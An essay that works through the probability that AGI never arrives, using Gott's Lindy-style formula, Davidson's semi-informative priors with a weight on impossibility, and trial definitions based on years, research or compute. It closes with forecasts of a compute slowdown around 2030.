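*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Like most people, Davidson dates the field of AI to the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. If AGI in this sense still doesn't exist in 2026, it has been absent for 70 years, and Gott's formula gives a chance of 70/(70 + t) that it stays absent for another t years. AGI then has a 12.5 percent chance of arriving within the next ten years, a 50 percent chance within 70, a 90 percent chance within 630, and a zero percent chance of never arriving.

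The average wait is infinite. If all waits longer than 630 years count as 630, the average is 161 years. With a cap of 6,930 years, the average is 322 years, and it grows without limit as the cap rises.

The dates depend heavily on when the count starts. Davidson also considers starting in 1800, for the industrial revolution, and in 2000, when he thinks computing power comparable to a human brain's became affordable.

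| Start of the count | Age in 2026 | AGI within ten years | Even odds by | 90% by | Chance of never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 226 years | 4% | 2252 | 4060 | 0 |
| 1956 | 70 years | 12.5% | 2096 | 2656 | 0 |
| 2000 | 26 years | 28% | 2052 | 2260 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column assume that only the arrival of AGI can end the count. But AGI was absent long before 1956. Research aimed at building it began then, and research can stop without succeeding. Gott adds a similar condition to his forecasts. In 1996 he gave 95 percent odds that the Chicago White Sox would go at least two more years without winning baseball's World Series but would win it before 5077, "if the team still existed then". If the 70 years measure unsuccessful research, his formula makes it certain only that this period will end, whether through success, abandonment or disaster. If four endings in five are successes,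 regardless of when the research ends, and nobody takes up abandoned research again, the chance that AGI never arrives is 20 percent.

### The median-wait test

A forecaster's median remaining wait shows whether she leaves any chance that the event never occurs. If the median is finite at every age, her survival function keeps halving toward zero, so she is certain the event will occur. If the survival function instead levels off at some positive π, it cannot halve again once it has fallen to 2π. From then on, she thinks the event is at least as likely never to occur as to occur, and her median remaining wait is infinite.

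The table compares three forecasters who start after ten years without the event. The first follows Lindy's law for the median. At the start, the second gives a 1 percent chance that the event never occurs and the third gives 10 percent, and both follow Lindy's law for the remaining probability.

| Years without the event | Median further wait, Lindy | With 1% on never | With 10% on never |
|---|---|---|---|
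| 10 | 10 years | 10 years | 12.5 years |
| 20 | 20 | 21 | 31 |
| 40 | 40 | 43 | 104 |
| 70 | 70 | 81 | 560 |
| 90 | 90 | 108 | infinite |
| 990 | 990 | infinite | infinite |

Under Lindy's law, the median wait for an event always grows in proportion to the time already passed without it. If we initially give a 10 percent probability to the event never occurring, the median wait grows faster and becomes infinite after 90 years without the event. If we give it 1 percent, the median wait stays fairly close to Lindy's law for a century and becomes infinite only after 990 years.

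### What age alone leaves out

Age is a poor guide when better information is available. In May 1993, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, and from that Gott calculated a 95 percent range of 3 to 4,953 days for the rest of his time in office. Gott narrowed the range to 72 to 4,295 days using the terms of earlier presidents, and to 226 to 2,796 days using the constitutional rules. Clinton left office 2,795 days later.

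Gott accepts that such estimates may be more accurate, but he recommends his formula where no comparable cases exist. Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines*, a page on a personal wiki, defends simple rules for AGI on similar grounds. It argues that someone who had never seen a building could reasonably estimate how long one will stand from its age alone, even though the answer would be wrong. Forecasters disagree about whether AGI has comparable cases. If they choose a class containing only completed projects, it can help them estimate when AGI will arrive but provides no evidence about whether it ever will.

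The choice of starting date is a similar problem for Laplace's rule. Davidson finds that moving the start from 1800 to 2000 raises the rule's probability of AGI by 2036 from 7 to 43 percent. He replies that the range is much narrower once the forecaster assigns a realistically low probability to success in the first year of research.

Davidson objects to Laplace's rule mainly because it makes early success too likely. It gives AGI a 91 percent chance in the first ten years of research, although ambitious projects rarely succeed so fast. Gott's formula has the same fault, since in 1957, when the field was one year old, it would also have given a 91 percent chance of AGI within ten years. Gott could answer that 1957 was a special time, like a wedding, where he refuses to apply his formula because the guests have come to witness a beginning. But Davidson argues that the early optimism also distorts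 later forecasts. A forecaster who already doubted that AGI would come quickly should give it a lower probability after decades of failure than one whose only reason for doubt is the failure itself. If Davidson is right, a 50 percent chance of AGI within another 70 years is too high. Correcting for this would push the forecast later, but it wouldn't by itself add any chance that AGI never arrives.

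An age of 70 years also doesn't show how much of the work is done. Cook, in *The longer it has taken, the longer it will take*, applies Lindy-style reasoning to an unfinished project and adds that anyone who knows specific pieces are complete should use that information. Davidson admits that his framework leaves out how close AGI is and how fast researchers are approaching it, which some people consider the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI. It would make them too low for a forecaster who thinks AGI is close.

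### "Always twenty years away"

People joke that AGI is always twenty years away. Such forecasts don't themselves imply that it will never arrive, though some people infer this. Someone whose median wait stays at twenty years, however long AGI has failed to appear, has a constant hazard rate of about 3.5 percent a year and is therefore certain that it will eventually arrive. A forecaster who followed Lindy's law from 1956 would have given a median wait of twenty years only in 1976. Her median would have been forty years in 1996 and seventy in 2026.

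The joke would imply never if every advance uncovered as much new work as it completed, so that twenty years' worth of work always remained. A long run of postponed dates is some evidence that this has happened so far, but concluding that the work will never be finished also requires assuming that the pattern will continue forever.

A forecaster who thinks in probabilities needs a different premise, a positive prior probability of never. Even then, how much failed forecasts raise her credence in never depends on what else she considered possible. Suppose that in 1956 she gave 45 percent to a constant rate of arrival with a median wait of 20 years, 45 percent to one with a median wait of 200 years, and 10 percent to never. Seventy years without AGI had a 9 percent chance under the fast rate and a 78 percent chance under the slow one. By 2026 her credence in the fast rate has fallen to 8 percent.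 Most of the difference has gone to the slow rate, which is now at 72 percent, and never has risen to 20 percent. Her credence in never will pass 50 percent only if AGI still hasn't arrived about 434 years after 1956.

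## What do semi-informative priors say about AGI never arriving?

A forecaster who wants to allow for the possibility that an event never occurs has to give that possibility a probability. Davidson did so for AGI in a March 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI, though he was mainly interested in when AGI might arrive. He asked what a person could reasonably have believed in 2021 if she had been isolated since 1956 and had learned only, once a year, how much time, research and computing power had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. Most of his results are for 2036, because Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, had written in 2016 that transformative AI had a better than 10 percent chance of arriving within twenty years.

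AGI has the same meaning here as in the Lindy calculations above. That definition requires AGI to cost no more than a human, which affects the chance that it never arrives.

### From one half to one in three hundred

Davidson begins with Laplace's rule of succession and counts each calendar year as a trial. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance that AGI arrives in 2021. The chance that it doesn't arrive in any of the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is 65/81, or about 80 percent, which leaves about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

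Davidson thinks this is much too high, because the rule gave AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year of research. Changing the length of a trial doesn't help, since the first trial gets 50 percent however short it is. With two-year trials the rule gives AGI an 83 percent chance in the first decade, and with monthly trials 99 percent. Davidson instead chooses the length of a trial and its chance of success together. If a forecaster decides that the first twenty years of research had a 10 percent chance of producing AGI, for example, it makes almost no difference whether she then counts in months or in years.

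His model needs four inputs. One is a start date, chosen so that earlier failures carry little information, and another is the definition of a trial. He also tries trials based on the growth of research or computing power, which give higher estimates, but calendar years from 1956 are enough to follow the reasoning about never. The remaining inputs describe the forecaster's beliefs. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance she gave to the first year, and the number of virtual successes, v, sets how firmly she held that opinion. After n failures, her chance of success on the next trial is

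1/(N + n/v).

This is the forecast from a beta prior with v in place of a. The forecaster reasons as if she had seen v successes and v(N − 1) failures before the real trials began. Laplace's rule is the case N = 2, v = 1. Davidson calls the prior semi-informative when its inputs come from common sense and comparisons with other projects.

Suppose someone puts the yearly chance at 1/100 and then sees a hundred years of failure. Her estimate falls to 1/200 if v = 1, to 1/1,100 if v = 0.1, and only to 1/110 if v = 10. Davidson thinks the estimate falls too far with v = 0.1, since a century of failure shouldn't astonish someone who expected a long wait, and too little with v = 10. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1.

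With v = 1, the yearly chances run 1/N, 1/(N + 1), 1/(N + 2) and so on. The harmonic forecast above was the case N = 10, and the same cancellation gives

S(n) = (N − 1)/(N + n − 1).

This is one half when n = N − 1, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 means even odds of AGI within 299 years.

To choose N, Davidson looked at several classes of comparable projects, though he calls the resulting arguments all fairly weak. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved, with a median time of 75 years. Because the list contains only successes, he adjusts downward to a conservative 25 percent chance of AGI in the first hundred years, which means N = 300. Notable mathematical conjectures have the best data, with about a 1/170 chance that an open one is resolved in the next year, but he considers them the least like AGI. Technologies that transformed work and society have been rare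 enough to suggest a chance below 1/130. He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value.

If the yearly chance of AGI starts at 1/300, or 0.33 percent, it falls to 0.27 percent by 2021. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 4.2 percent.

None of this allows for never. S(n) goes to zero for every N, and with other values of v the yearly chance still falls only in proportion to 1/n. Davidson acknowledges this. As long as the inputs to research keep growing without limit, he writes, his priors imply that "AGI will happen eventually, even if it's not for a very long time". The wait can be very long indeed. With N = 300 and half a virtual success, there is a 1.1 percent chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years of effort. With one virtual success the chance is 0.025 percent. (His table gives 0.002 percent, apparently because of a slipped decimal point.)

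### A separate weight for "impossible"

To allow for never, Davidson gives some initial weight to the hypothesis that AGI is impossible and spreads the rest over his ordinary priors. This is a point mass at zero, and it follows the same arithmetic as Haldane's. Failure is certain if AGI is impossible and has probability S(n) otherwise, so n failures multiply the odds on "impossible" by 1/S(n). With v = 1, that factor is

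1 + n/(N − 1).

An initial weight of 20 percent on AGI never arriving corresponds to odds of 0.25. With N = 300, the 64 failures up to 2020 multiply the odds by 1 + 64/299, or 1.214, which gives odds of 0.304 and a probability of 23.3 percent. If 2026 also ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures, the factor will be 1.234, and the probability will be 23.6 percent, about 0.3 percentage points higher. If AGI still did not arrive, the probability would not reach 50 percent until 2853.

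Every forecaster in the table starts at 20 percent, but the update is much larger for one who expected early success. Davidson gives the 2020 and 2036 figures for all first-trial probabilities except 1/2, and the other figures come from the same formulas.

| First-trial probability | Weight on impossible, end of 2020 | Weight on impossible, end of 2026 | AGI by 2036 if the weight is zero | AGI by 2036 with the weight |
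|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 21% | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 24% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 30% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 38% | 12% | 7.9% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 54% | 16% | 7.7% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 69% | 18% | 5.9% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 95% | 20% | 1.1% |

The forecast for AGI by 2036, in the last column, peaks at 8.2 percent when the first-trial probability is about 1/33, and falls as that probability increases further. Someone who started with Laplace's first-trial probability and a 20 percent chance that AGI is impossible should now be nearly sure that it is impossible.

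Davidson considers the updates for high first-trial probabilities implausibly large. He takes this as a strong reason to prefer values below 1/20 and a weak reason to prefer values below 1/100. He reasons backward that if 64 years of failure should not leave anyone mostly convinced that AGI is impossible, then nobody should have been so confident of early success.

The argument works only against someone who is committed to a single first-trial probability. If that probability is 1/20, AGI had a 77 percent chance of arriving by 2020, so its absence is surprising, and the only other explanation is that AGI is impossible. But if a forecaster starts with 20 percent on AGI being impossible, 40 percent on a first-trial probability of 1/20 and 40 percent on 1/1,000, her credence that AGI is impossible rises to only 30 percent by the end of 2020. Most of the credence that 1/20 loses goes to 1/1,000,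 the hypothesis that AGI is possible but very hard. She can therefore give 1/20 a good deal of weight without drawing a dramatic conclusion about impossibility.

The weights must be updated, though, and Davidson admits that he once thought this was optional. In his example, Alex has two theories about a red button: either each press has a 50 percent chance of making a sound, or the button never makes one. Alex gives each theory 50 percent and refuses to update these weights, so he puts the chance of a sound at 25 percent on every press. He therefore gives three silent presses in a row a chance of 0.75³, or 42 percent, even though he gives 50 percent to the theory that every press will be silent.

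Suppose a forecaster takes the yearly probabilities 1/(N + n) and reduces each one by 20 percent to allow for AGI being impossible. The sum of 0.8/(N + n) is still infinite, so her forecast implies that AGI will certainly arrive eventually. To keep a 20 percent chance that it never arrives, she has to increase the discount after each year without AGI, because each such year makes it more likely that AGI is impossible. The yearly probability then eventually falls in proportion to 1/n², which is fast enough for the sum to be finite.

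### The headline figures

For his final estimates, Davidson averages over several versions of the model, including some that count research or computing power instead of years. He sets their initial weights by intuition, then updates them to account for AGI not having arrived by 2020.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
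| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The central estimate gives an 80 percent chance of no AGI by 2100, but most of that is the chance that AGI arrives after 2100. In the simpler version that uses only calendar years, with N = 300 and an initial 10 percent probability that AGI is impossible, the probabilities at the end of 2020 are 12 percent that AGI is impossible, 16 percent that it arrives by 2100 and 72 percent that it arrives later.

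The low estimate is low almost entirely because of the belief, held before any research began, that AGI would take many centuries. Its larger weight on impossibility has little effect. At a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, the 20 percent weight lowers the forecast for 2036 only from 1.5 to 1.2 percent.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the model, gives about 2044 as the date by which AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving, and "after 2100" as the date for both 50 and 90 percent. The 90 percent entry is misleading because no such date exists. The central estimate starts with a 10 percent probability that AGI is impossible, and each year without AGI raises that probability, so the chance that AGI ever arrives is below 90 percent.

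The guide also mistakenly gives Davidson's preferred first-trial probability as 4 percent, which is close to his calendar-year forecast for 2036. This error would greatly affect the probability that AGI never arrives. With a first-trial probability of 4 percent, an initial 20 percent probability that AGI is impossible would have grown to 48 percent by 2020.

### Several requirements at once

AGI may require several separate achievements, such as good planning, good memory and the ability to learn from few examples. Davidson therefore tries a "conjunctive" model, in which each requirement has its own semi-informative prior and AGI arrives when researchers have met the last one. The yearly probability then starts very low, rises for some decades and slowly declines. He finds this more believable than a model in which AGI was most likely to arrive in the first year of research. The conjunctive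 model changes the near-term forecast only modestly. If the chance of AGI in the first hundred years stays at 25 percent, the estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2 percent with one requirement to 5.4 percent with two and 6.9 percent with a hundred.

If researchers are certain to meet each requirement eventually, the number of requirements has no effect on the chance that AGI never arrives. But if each requirement has even a small chance of never being met, those chances accumulate. Davidson doesn't calculate the total, but his model makes it easy to do so. With four independent requirements, each with a 5 percent chance of never being met, the chance that AGI never arrives is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 percent. With ten such requirements, it is 40 percent.

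A forecaster who considers 5 percent a modest chance of failure for each of four requirements may not notice that, if the failures are independent, this implies an 18.5 percent chance that AGI never arrives. Davidson calls independence fairly unrealistic. If all four requirements face one common obstacle, such as some limit on what computers can do, they fail together and the chance that AGI never arrives is 5 percent. If the four are instead alternative routes to AGI, any one of which is enough, and they fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000.

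The probability that AGI never arrives also depends on what the forecaster knows about progress. Suppose each of the four requirements, if it can be met at all, has a first-trial probability of 1/42. If all four are possible, there is a 25 percent chance that all will be met within a century. If AGI is still absent after 70 years and the forecaster knows only that at least one requirement remains, as in Davidson's application of the model, her probability that AGI will never arrive rises from 18.5 to 21 percent. It would be 12 percent if she knew that exactly one remained, and 41 percent if she knew that all four did.

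The independence assumption also has odd effects here. Davidson imagines a thousand requirements, of which researchers have met 997. In the model, those successes don't affect the probability of meeting the last three, though common sense suggests that researchers will probably meet them as well. Even with a first-trial probability of one half for each, three requirements that have gone unmet since 1956 have only a 0.8 percent chance of all being met by 2036.

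### Impossible, or possible and never built

In the model, "impossible" means that the chance of success is exactly zero in every trial. Davidson gives this possibility little weight because most relevant experts regard AGI as feasible in principle and because humans already have general intelligence. The second reason is weaker for his definition of AGI, which requires computer programs to do the same work as humans at no greater cost. Human brains show that matter can think, but not that programs can meet this requirement. If programs could do the work but always cost ten times as much as the people they replaced, AGI in his sense would never arrive.

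His 10 percent also covers worlds in which AGI is possible but comes very late. He gives some credence to the view that AGI contains so many independent parts that nobody had a real chance of building it in the first hundred years, and a footnote explains that he allowed for this by raising the weight on AGI being impossible. The substitution is harmless for a forecast to 2036, since neither AGI that is a thousand years away nor AGI that can't exist would arrive by then. But it makes the 10 percent too high to use as his probability that AGI never arrives.

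In another respect, this chance of AGI never arriving is too low, because people could stop trying to build AGI even if it is possible. Davidson's claim that AGI eventually becomes certain holds only if the inputs to research keep growing, and he counts no trial in a year without research. If trials stop, the yearly probabilities have a finite sum, and some chance that AGI never arrives remains under any prior.

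The next table again uses calendar years with N = 300 and an initial 10 percent probability that AGI is impossible. It covers the case where AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, and research continues from then for a fixed period before stopping for good.

| Further years of research | AGI is impossible | AGI is possible, but nobody builds it | Total chance of never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 69% | 81% |
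| 1,000 | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 3% | 15% |
| Unlimited | 12% | 0 | 12% |

Unless research lasts for thousands of years, the chance that AGI never arrives depends more on how long research lasts than on the probability assigned to AGI being impossible. Nobody knows how long research will last. If it has a 0.1 percent chance of ending permanently each year, regardless of how hard AGI is, the total chance that AGI never arrives is 48 percent.

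AGI might never arrive because it is impossible or because nobody builds it, and the passing of time also affects these two probabilities differently. A year of failed research is evidence that AGI is impossible, or at least difficult. If research stops, the passing years aren't evidence about how feasible AGI is, but a long halt would be a reason to think that it will never be built.

### Objections to the model

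A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* argues that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial" at building AGI, and even less sense to give that trial a probability and tie the success of all later trials to it. The commenter concludes that the prior is useless rather than semi-informative.

Davidson's report partly answers this by having the forecaster start from a judgement about a longer period, such as a 25 percent chance of AGI in the first century of research, and work back to the first-trial probability, rather than judge 1957 directly. This deals with the vagueness of the first trial. But it doesn't show why chances in the distant future should follow from a judgement about the first century, and the chance that AGI never arrives depends entirely on the distant future.

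A related objection is that research isn't a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success, since later work builds on earlier work. Davidson addresses this in his report and again in a reply to two of his academic reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. He answers that a forecaster can start the count later or switch to the conjunctive model. He also argues that the formula can be used without assuming trials, as a distribution over how much effort AGI will take. He expects any other reasonable distribution with the same inputs to change the figure for 2036 by less than a factor of two.

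That last argument may well be right about 2036, but it doesn't apply to whether AGI ever arrives. Davidson holds the chance of AGI in the first hundred years fixed and asks how much the shape of the curve could change the probability for 2020 to 2036. Two curves can agree closely over that whole period even if one eventually totals 100 percent and the other 80. Every distribution in his family totals 100 percent, so he had to add the weight on impossibility separately.

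Robin Hanson, another reviewer of the report, opens his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by saying that the introduction of an ideal mathematical paper makes the assumptions clear, while in others readers have to dig for them. Readers of Davidson's published version have to dig to learn that his priors make AGI certain eventually, because he admits this only in the last section before the conclusion.

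Another worry is that the same method would give a respectable probability to absurd events, such as the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs would be different. Alchemists had been failing for a very long time, no serious scientific field is pursuing their goal today, and the initial weight on impossibility should be higher. This is reasonable, but it makes the result depend heavily on a number that he sets by intuition. Some reviewers proposed comparing AGI with ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, flying to the moon and turning lead into gold cheaply. Davidson says he isn't sure what first-trial probabilities these would suggest. They might be more useful for setting the weight on impossibility, because they include one goal that people achieved and several that they haven't, while his list of 11 scientific projects contains only successes.

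### More years of failure, and other evidence

Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against building it soon. With N = 300, the yearly chance of AGI was 1/364 after 2020 and would be 1/370 after 2026, a fall of less than 2 percent in six years. The record of failure curbs extreme optimism, since even Laplace's prior gives only a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. But a forecaster who puts that chance at 1 percent must base most of her doubt on something other than this record.

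He also reports a larger drop. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8.0 to 4.6 percent. Most of this drop occurs because the window has shrunk from 16 years to 11, which with a constant yearly chance would alone lower the estimate to 5.6 percent. The remaining percentage point comes from updating on the failure to develop AGI by 2025 and from the timing of the trials he counts in research and computing power.

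The model assigns such a low probability to AGI arriving in any given year because it excludes all evidence of how close AGI is. Davidson offers his figures as a starting point that forecasters can raise or lower based on such evidence. Experts in surveys, for example, have given higher probabilities for the coming decades.

Because semi-informative priors exclude all evidence except whether AGI has arrived, every year without AGI raises the weight on impossibility, even a year of rapid progress, and only AGI itself can lower it. A forecaster who admits other evidence can lower the weight sooner. Suppose her weight on impossibility has risen from 20 to 23.6 percent after 70 years without AGI, and she then sees advances that she considers three times as likely if AGI is possible as if it isn't. Her odds that AGI is impossible fall from 0.309 to 0.103, which brings her weight on impossibility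 down to 9.3 percent, less than half of where it started.

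## Does it matter whether we count years, research or computing power?

If a trial is a calendar year of research, 2027 counts as one more trial whether ten people or a million work on AI that year. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4 percent when he counts calendar years, 8 percent when he counts research and 15 percent when he counts computing power. The choice matters even more for the chance that AGI never arrives, because research and computing power may stop growing even as the years continue to add up.

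Let K be the number of trials that will ever take place, and p the chance of success in each. A forecaster who is unsure of both should say that

chance of never = E[(1 − p)^K].

If K is infinite, the event has a positive probability of never occurring only if the forecaster puts a point mass at p = 0, as before. If K is finite, (1 − p)^K is positive for every p below one. So a forecaster who puts no point mass at zero and rules out p = 1 gives a positive probability to the event never occurring exactly when she thinks the total number of trials may be finite. She can be certain that endless research would produce AGI and still doubt that AGI will arrive, because she doubts that research will continue forever.

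### One percent more research

Davidson's preferred research trial is a 1 percent rise in the total number of researcher-years so far. It comes from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L·A^φ.

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ sets whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. During the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved by a roughly steady percentage each year, which suggests that φ is below one. If so, A^(1−φ) grows in proportion to total research once the starting level is too small to matter, and each 1 percent increase in total research improves technology by a fixed percentage. Davidson also assumes that every 1 percent improvement in technology has the same unknown chance of leading to AGI. He rejects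 the simpler method of counting each researcher-year as a trial, because in a growing field that would concentrate most of the chance of AGI in a period of about twenty years.

If there is one virtual success and the next trial has a 1/400 chance of success, the chance that m more trials all fail is 399/(399 + m), as with calendar years. Growth in total research by a factor of F amounts to ln F/ln 1.01 trials, or about 70 for a doubling and 694 for a thousandfold increase.

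Davidson estimates, mainly from the number of published papers, that AI research grows about 11 percent a year. This gives 10.5 trials a year and a hazard rate of about 1/(38 + t). If growth were 4.3 percent, the hazard rate would be about 1/(94 + t). The chance that AGI has arrived would then reach 50 percent after 94 years instead of 38, but both hazard rates approach 1/t, so AGI is certain to arrive eventually in both cases.

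If the workforce stops growing, trials become rarer. After a long period of 11 percent growth, all the research ever done equals about 9.6 years of work at the current level. A constant workforce therefore takes 9.6 years to double the total, then 19 years to double it again, then 38. The number of trials grows like the logarithm of time, and the hazard rate falls like 1/(t ln t), as in Abel's series. AGI is still certain to arrive eventually, but the chance that it has arrived takes about 500 years to reach 50 percent, 1.4 million years to reach 75 percent, and about 3 × 10¹⁶ years to reach 90 percent.

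The total amount of future research can be bounded even if research never stops. If the workforce shrinks by 1 percent a year, some researchers will always be left, but all their future work will add up to only about a hundred years of research at today's level.

| Research from now on | Trials in the next 100 years | Trials ever | No AGI after 100 years | No AGI after 1,000 years | Chance of never |
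|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 11% a year | 1,049 | unlimited | 28% | 4% | 0 |
| Workforce stays constant | 245 | unlimited | 62% | 46% | 0 |
| Workforce shrinks by 1% a year | 204 | 245 | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| Total doubles, then research stops | 70 | 70 | 85% | 85% | 85% |

A constant workforce and a slowly shrinking one give similar forecasts for a century, although only the shrinking one leaves a chance that AGI never arrives.

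The figure of 1/400 is a round number, and Davidson's central inputs imply a lower one. He sets the first-trial probability for research so that a field growing at 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, gets the same forecast as it would from counting calendar years. That probability is about 1/1,270. After 70 years of growth at 11 percent without AGI, the next trial has about a 1/2,000 chance of producing it. The table gives the chance that AGI never arrives, for both figures, if research stops after its total has grown by a given factor.

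| Total research grows by a factor of | Trials left | Chance of never, starting from 1/400 | Starting from 1/2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 85% | 97% |
| 10 | 231 | 63% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 694 | 37% | 74% |
| 1 million | 1,388 | 22% | 59% |
| 1 trillion | 2,777 | 13% | 42% |

The chance that the event never occurs falls slowly because each tenfold increase adds only 231 trials, and earlier failures have already lowered each new trial's chance of success.

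Davidson expects the number of AI researchers to level off eventually, and he models a case in which it grows until about 2100 and then stays constant. Seen from 1956, the chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years of effort is 41 percent if the number grows by 4.3 percent a year before levelling off, and 28 percent if it grows by 12.9 percent. The chance was 0.025 percent with calendar-year trials and one virtual success. He presents this result as convenient for readers who think his calendar-year model gives too little weight to very long waits. A model in which AGI is formally certain can therefore also give a 41 percent chance that it takes longer than our species has existed.

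### The largest training run

For computing power, Davidson defines a trial as a 1 percent rise in the largest amount ever used to develop a single AI system. He uses that amount as a proxy for the total used in all AI research, which is harder to measure and forecast.

The proxy is reasonable for a forecast to 2036, but it can change whether AGI might never arrive. Suppose the largest training run reaches some maximum size and companies repeat runs of that size forever. The total computing power used keeps growing, so the number of trials based on that total keeps growing logarithmically and AGI is certain to arrive eventually. Trials based on the largest run stop when it reaches its maximum size, so AGI may never arrive. The limit on run size doesn't affect trials based on calendar years.

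A forecaster who is unsure which definition is right has to average over them. Suppose she gives a third of her credence to each, expects a constant workforce, and thinks the largest run will level off after growing another thousandfold. If she puts the current chance per compute trial at 1/400, the compute definition gives a 37 percent chance that the event never occurs. The other two definitions give zero, so her overall chance is a third of 37 percent, or 12 percent.

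In his own projection, Davidson assumes that spending on the largest run stays constant after 2036 while the cost of computing halves every 2.5 years, which gives about 28 trials a year. The total number of trials can grow without limit only if the cost of computing can keep falling without limit.

### The forecast slowdown around 2030

In 2025 and 2026, several writers argued that AI progress will slow if AGI hasn't arrived by about 2030. *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that investment in computing power and research can't keep growing at current rates much beyond that year, so either AI soon becomes good enough to speed up its own development or progress slows significantly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts in an interview with Limitless that energy, advanced chip capacity and the share of GDP available for training will all run short by 2028, or 2030 at the latest.

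*Slowdown After 2028* gives the most detailed figures on spending. The computing power of the largest training systems was growing by a factor of about 3.55 a year, partly because their cost was rising by a factor of 2.35 a year. At that pace a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The post describes the first figure as barely plausible and the second as out of reach unless AI has become far more capable by then. Once spending stops rising, computing power grows only through improvements in price, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Repeating the roughly 2,000-fold growth from 2022 to 2028 would then take until about 2050.

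This cuts the number of 1 percent trials from 127 a year to 34. The yearly chance of AGI drops to about a quarter of its previous level and the wait becomes almost four times as long, but AGI remains certain because the trials continue. A commenter on the post expects chip production to keep growing and puts the later rate at 1.56 a year, or about 45 trials, but this would change only the date AGI arrives.

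Neither rate can last forever, though. At a factor of 1.4 a year, computing power would grow about 10⁴⁴-fold in three centuries. If prices stop falling at some physical limit and spending stays flat, the largest training run has a maximum size after all. The argument that the event may never occur would then depend on that limit, which may be far off, rather than on investment around 2030.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes a more gradual slowdown. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a new data centre takes one to two years to build and an advanced chip factory takes four to five. Investors also want to see returns before they commit more money. The article estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the delay, so a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

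This estimate covers only the next few steps. If the pattern continued, with each tenfold increase taking a year longer than the last, the number of tenfold increases would grow like the square root of time, and the hazard rate would fall towards 1/(2t). The sum of that rate over time is infinite, so AGI would still be certain to arrive eventually, even if the delays kept lengthening forever. Epoch AI also gives reasons why the delays may be shorter, such as xAI's Colossus data centre, which took 122 days to build, and the possibility of a government crash programme.

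Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, relate computing power to the time horizon of AI systems, as measured by the testing organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI completes with 50 percent reliability. In the paper's model, progress in algorithms depends on the computing power available for experiments, and the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power, so halving one halves the other. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found a roughly straight line between the logarithms of computing power and time horizon, though they don't regard this as decisive.

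Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, and find that AI reaches one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. These dates may be too late, because they start from a trend in which the time horizon doubles every seven months, while METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The projections also assume that growth continues at a lower but steady rate, which leaves no chance that AI never reaches these tasks.

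If each 1 percent improvement in algorithmic efficiency is a trial, AGI is still certain in this model even when computing power stops growing. In the underlying equation, a fixed amount of computing power keeps producing new algorithms, and their efficiency rises as a power of time. The number of trials therefore grows like the logarithm of time, as it does for a constant workforce. The proportional rule gives a growth rate of zero in this case, but that is only the long-run rate and does not mean the total is bounded.

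Toby Ord comes closest to describing a bounded total. In a conversation with 80,000 Hours, he says that halving the remaining error of AI models has taken about a million times as much computing power. Another halving would take a further millionfold increase, and at the next one "probably it's game over". If progress stopped after one more halving, that would correspond to 1,388 trials and, with a starting chance of 1/400, a 22 percent chance that the event never occurs. But Ord is describing one way of improving AI, and his forecast in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* is milder, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026".

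*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* replies that developers have twice found a new approach when an old one ran short. It adds that even if investment stays at a constant share of GDP, better algorithms give a factor of about 3 a year and better hardware about 1.4, together a tenfold increase every 1.6 years. At that pace a millionfold increase takes less than ten years. The factor of 3 may not hold, because algorithms may improve more slowly when researchers have less new computing power to experiment with. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, a fall in the yearly growth factor of computing power from 3.55 to 1.4 would reduce the factor for algorithms to about 1.3, and the millionfold increase would take 22 years.

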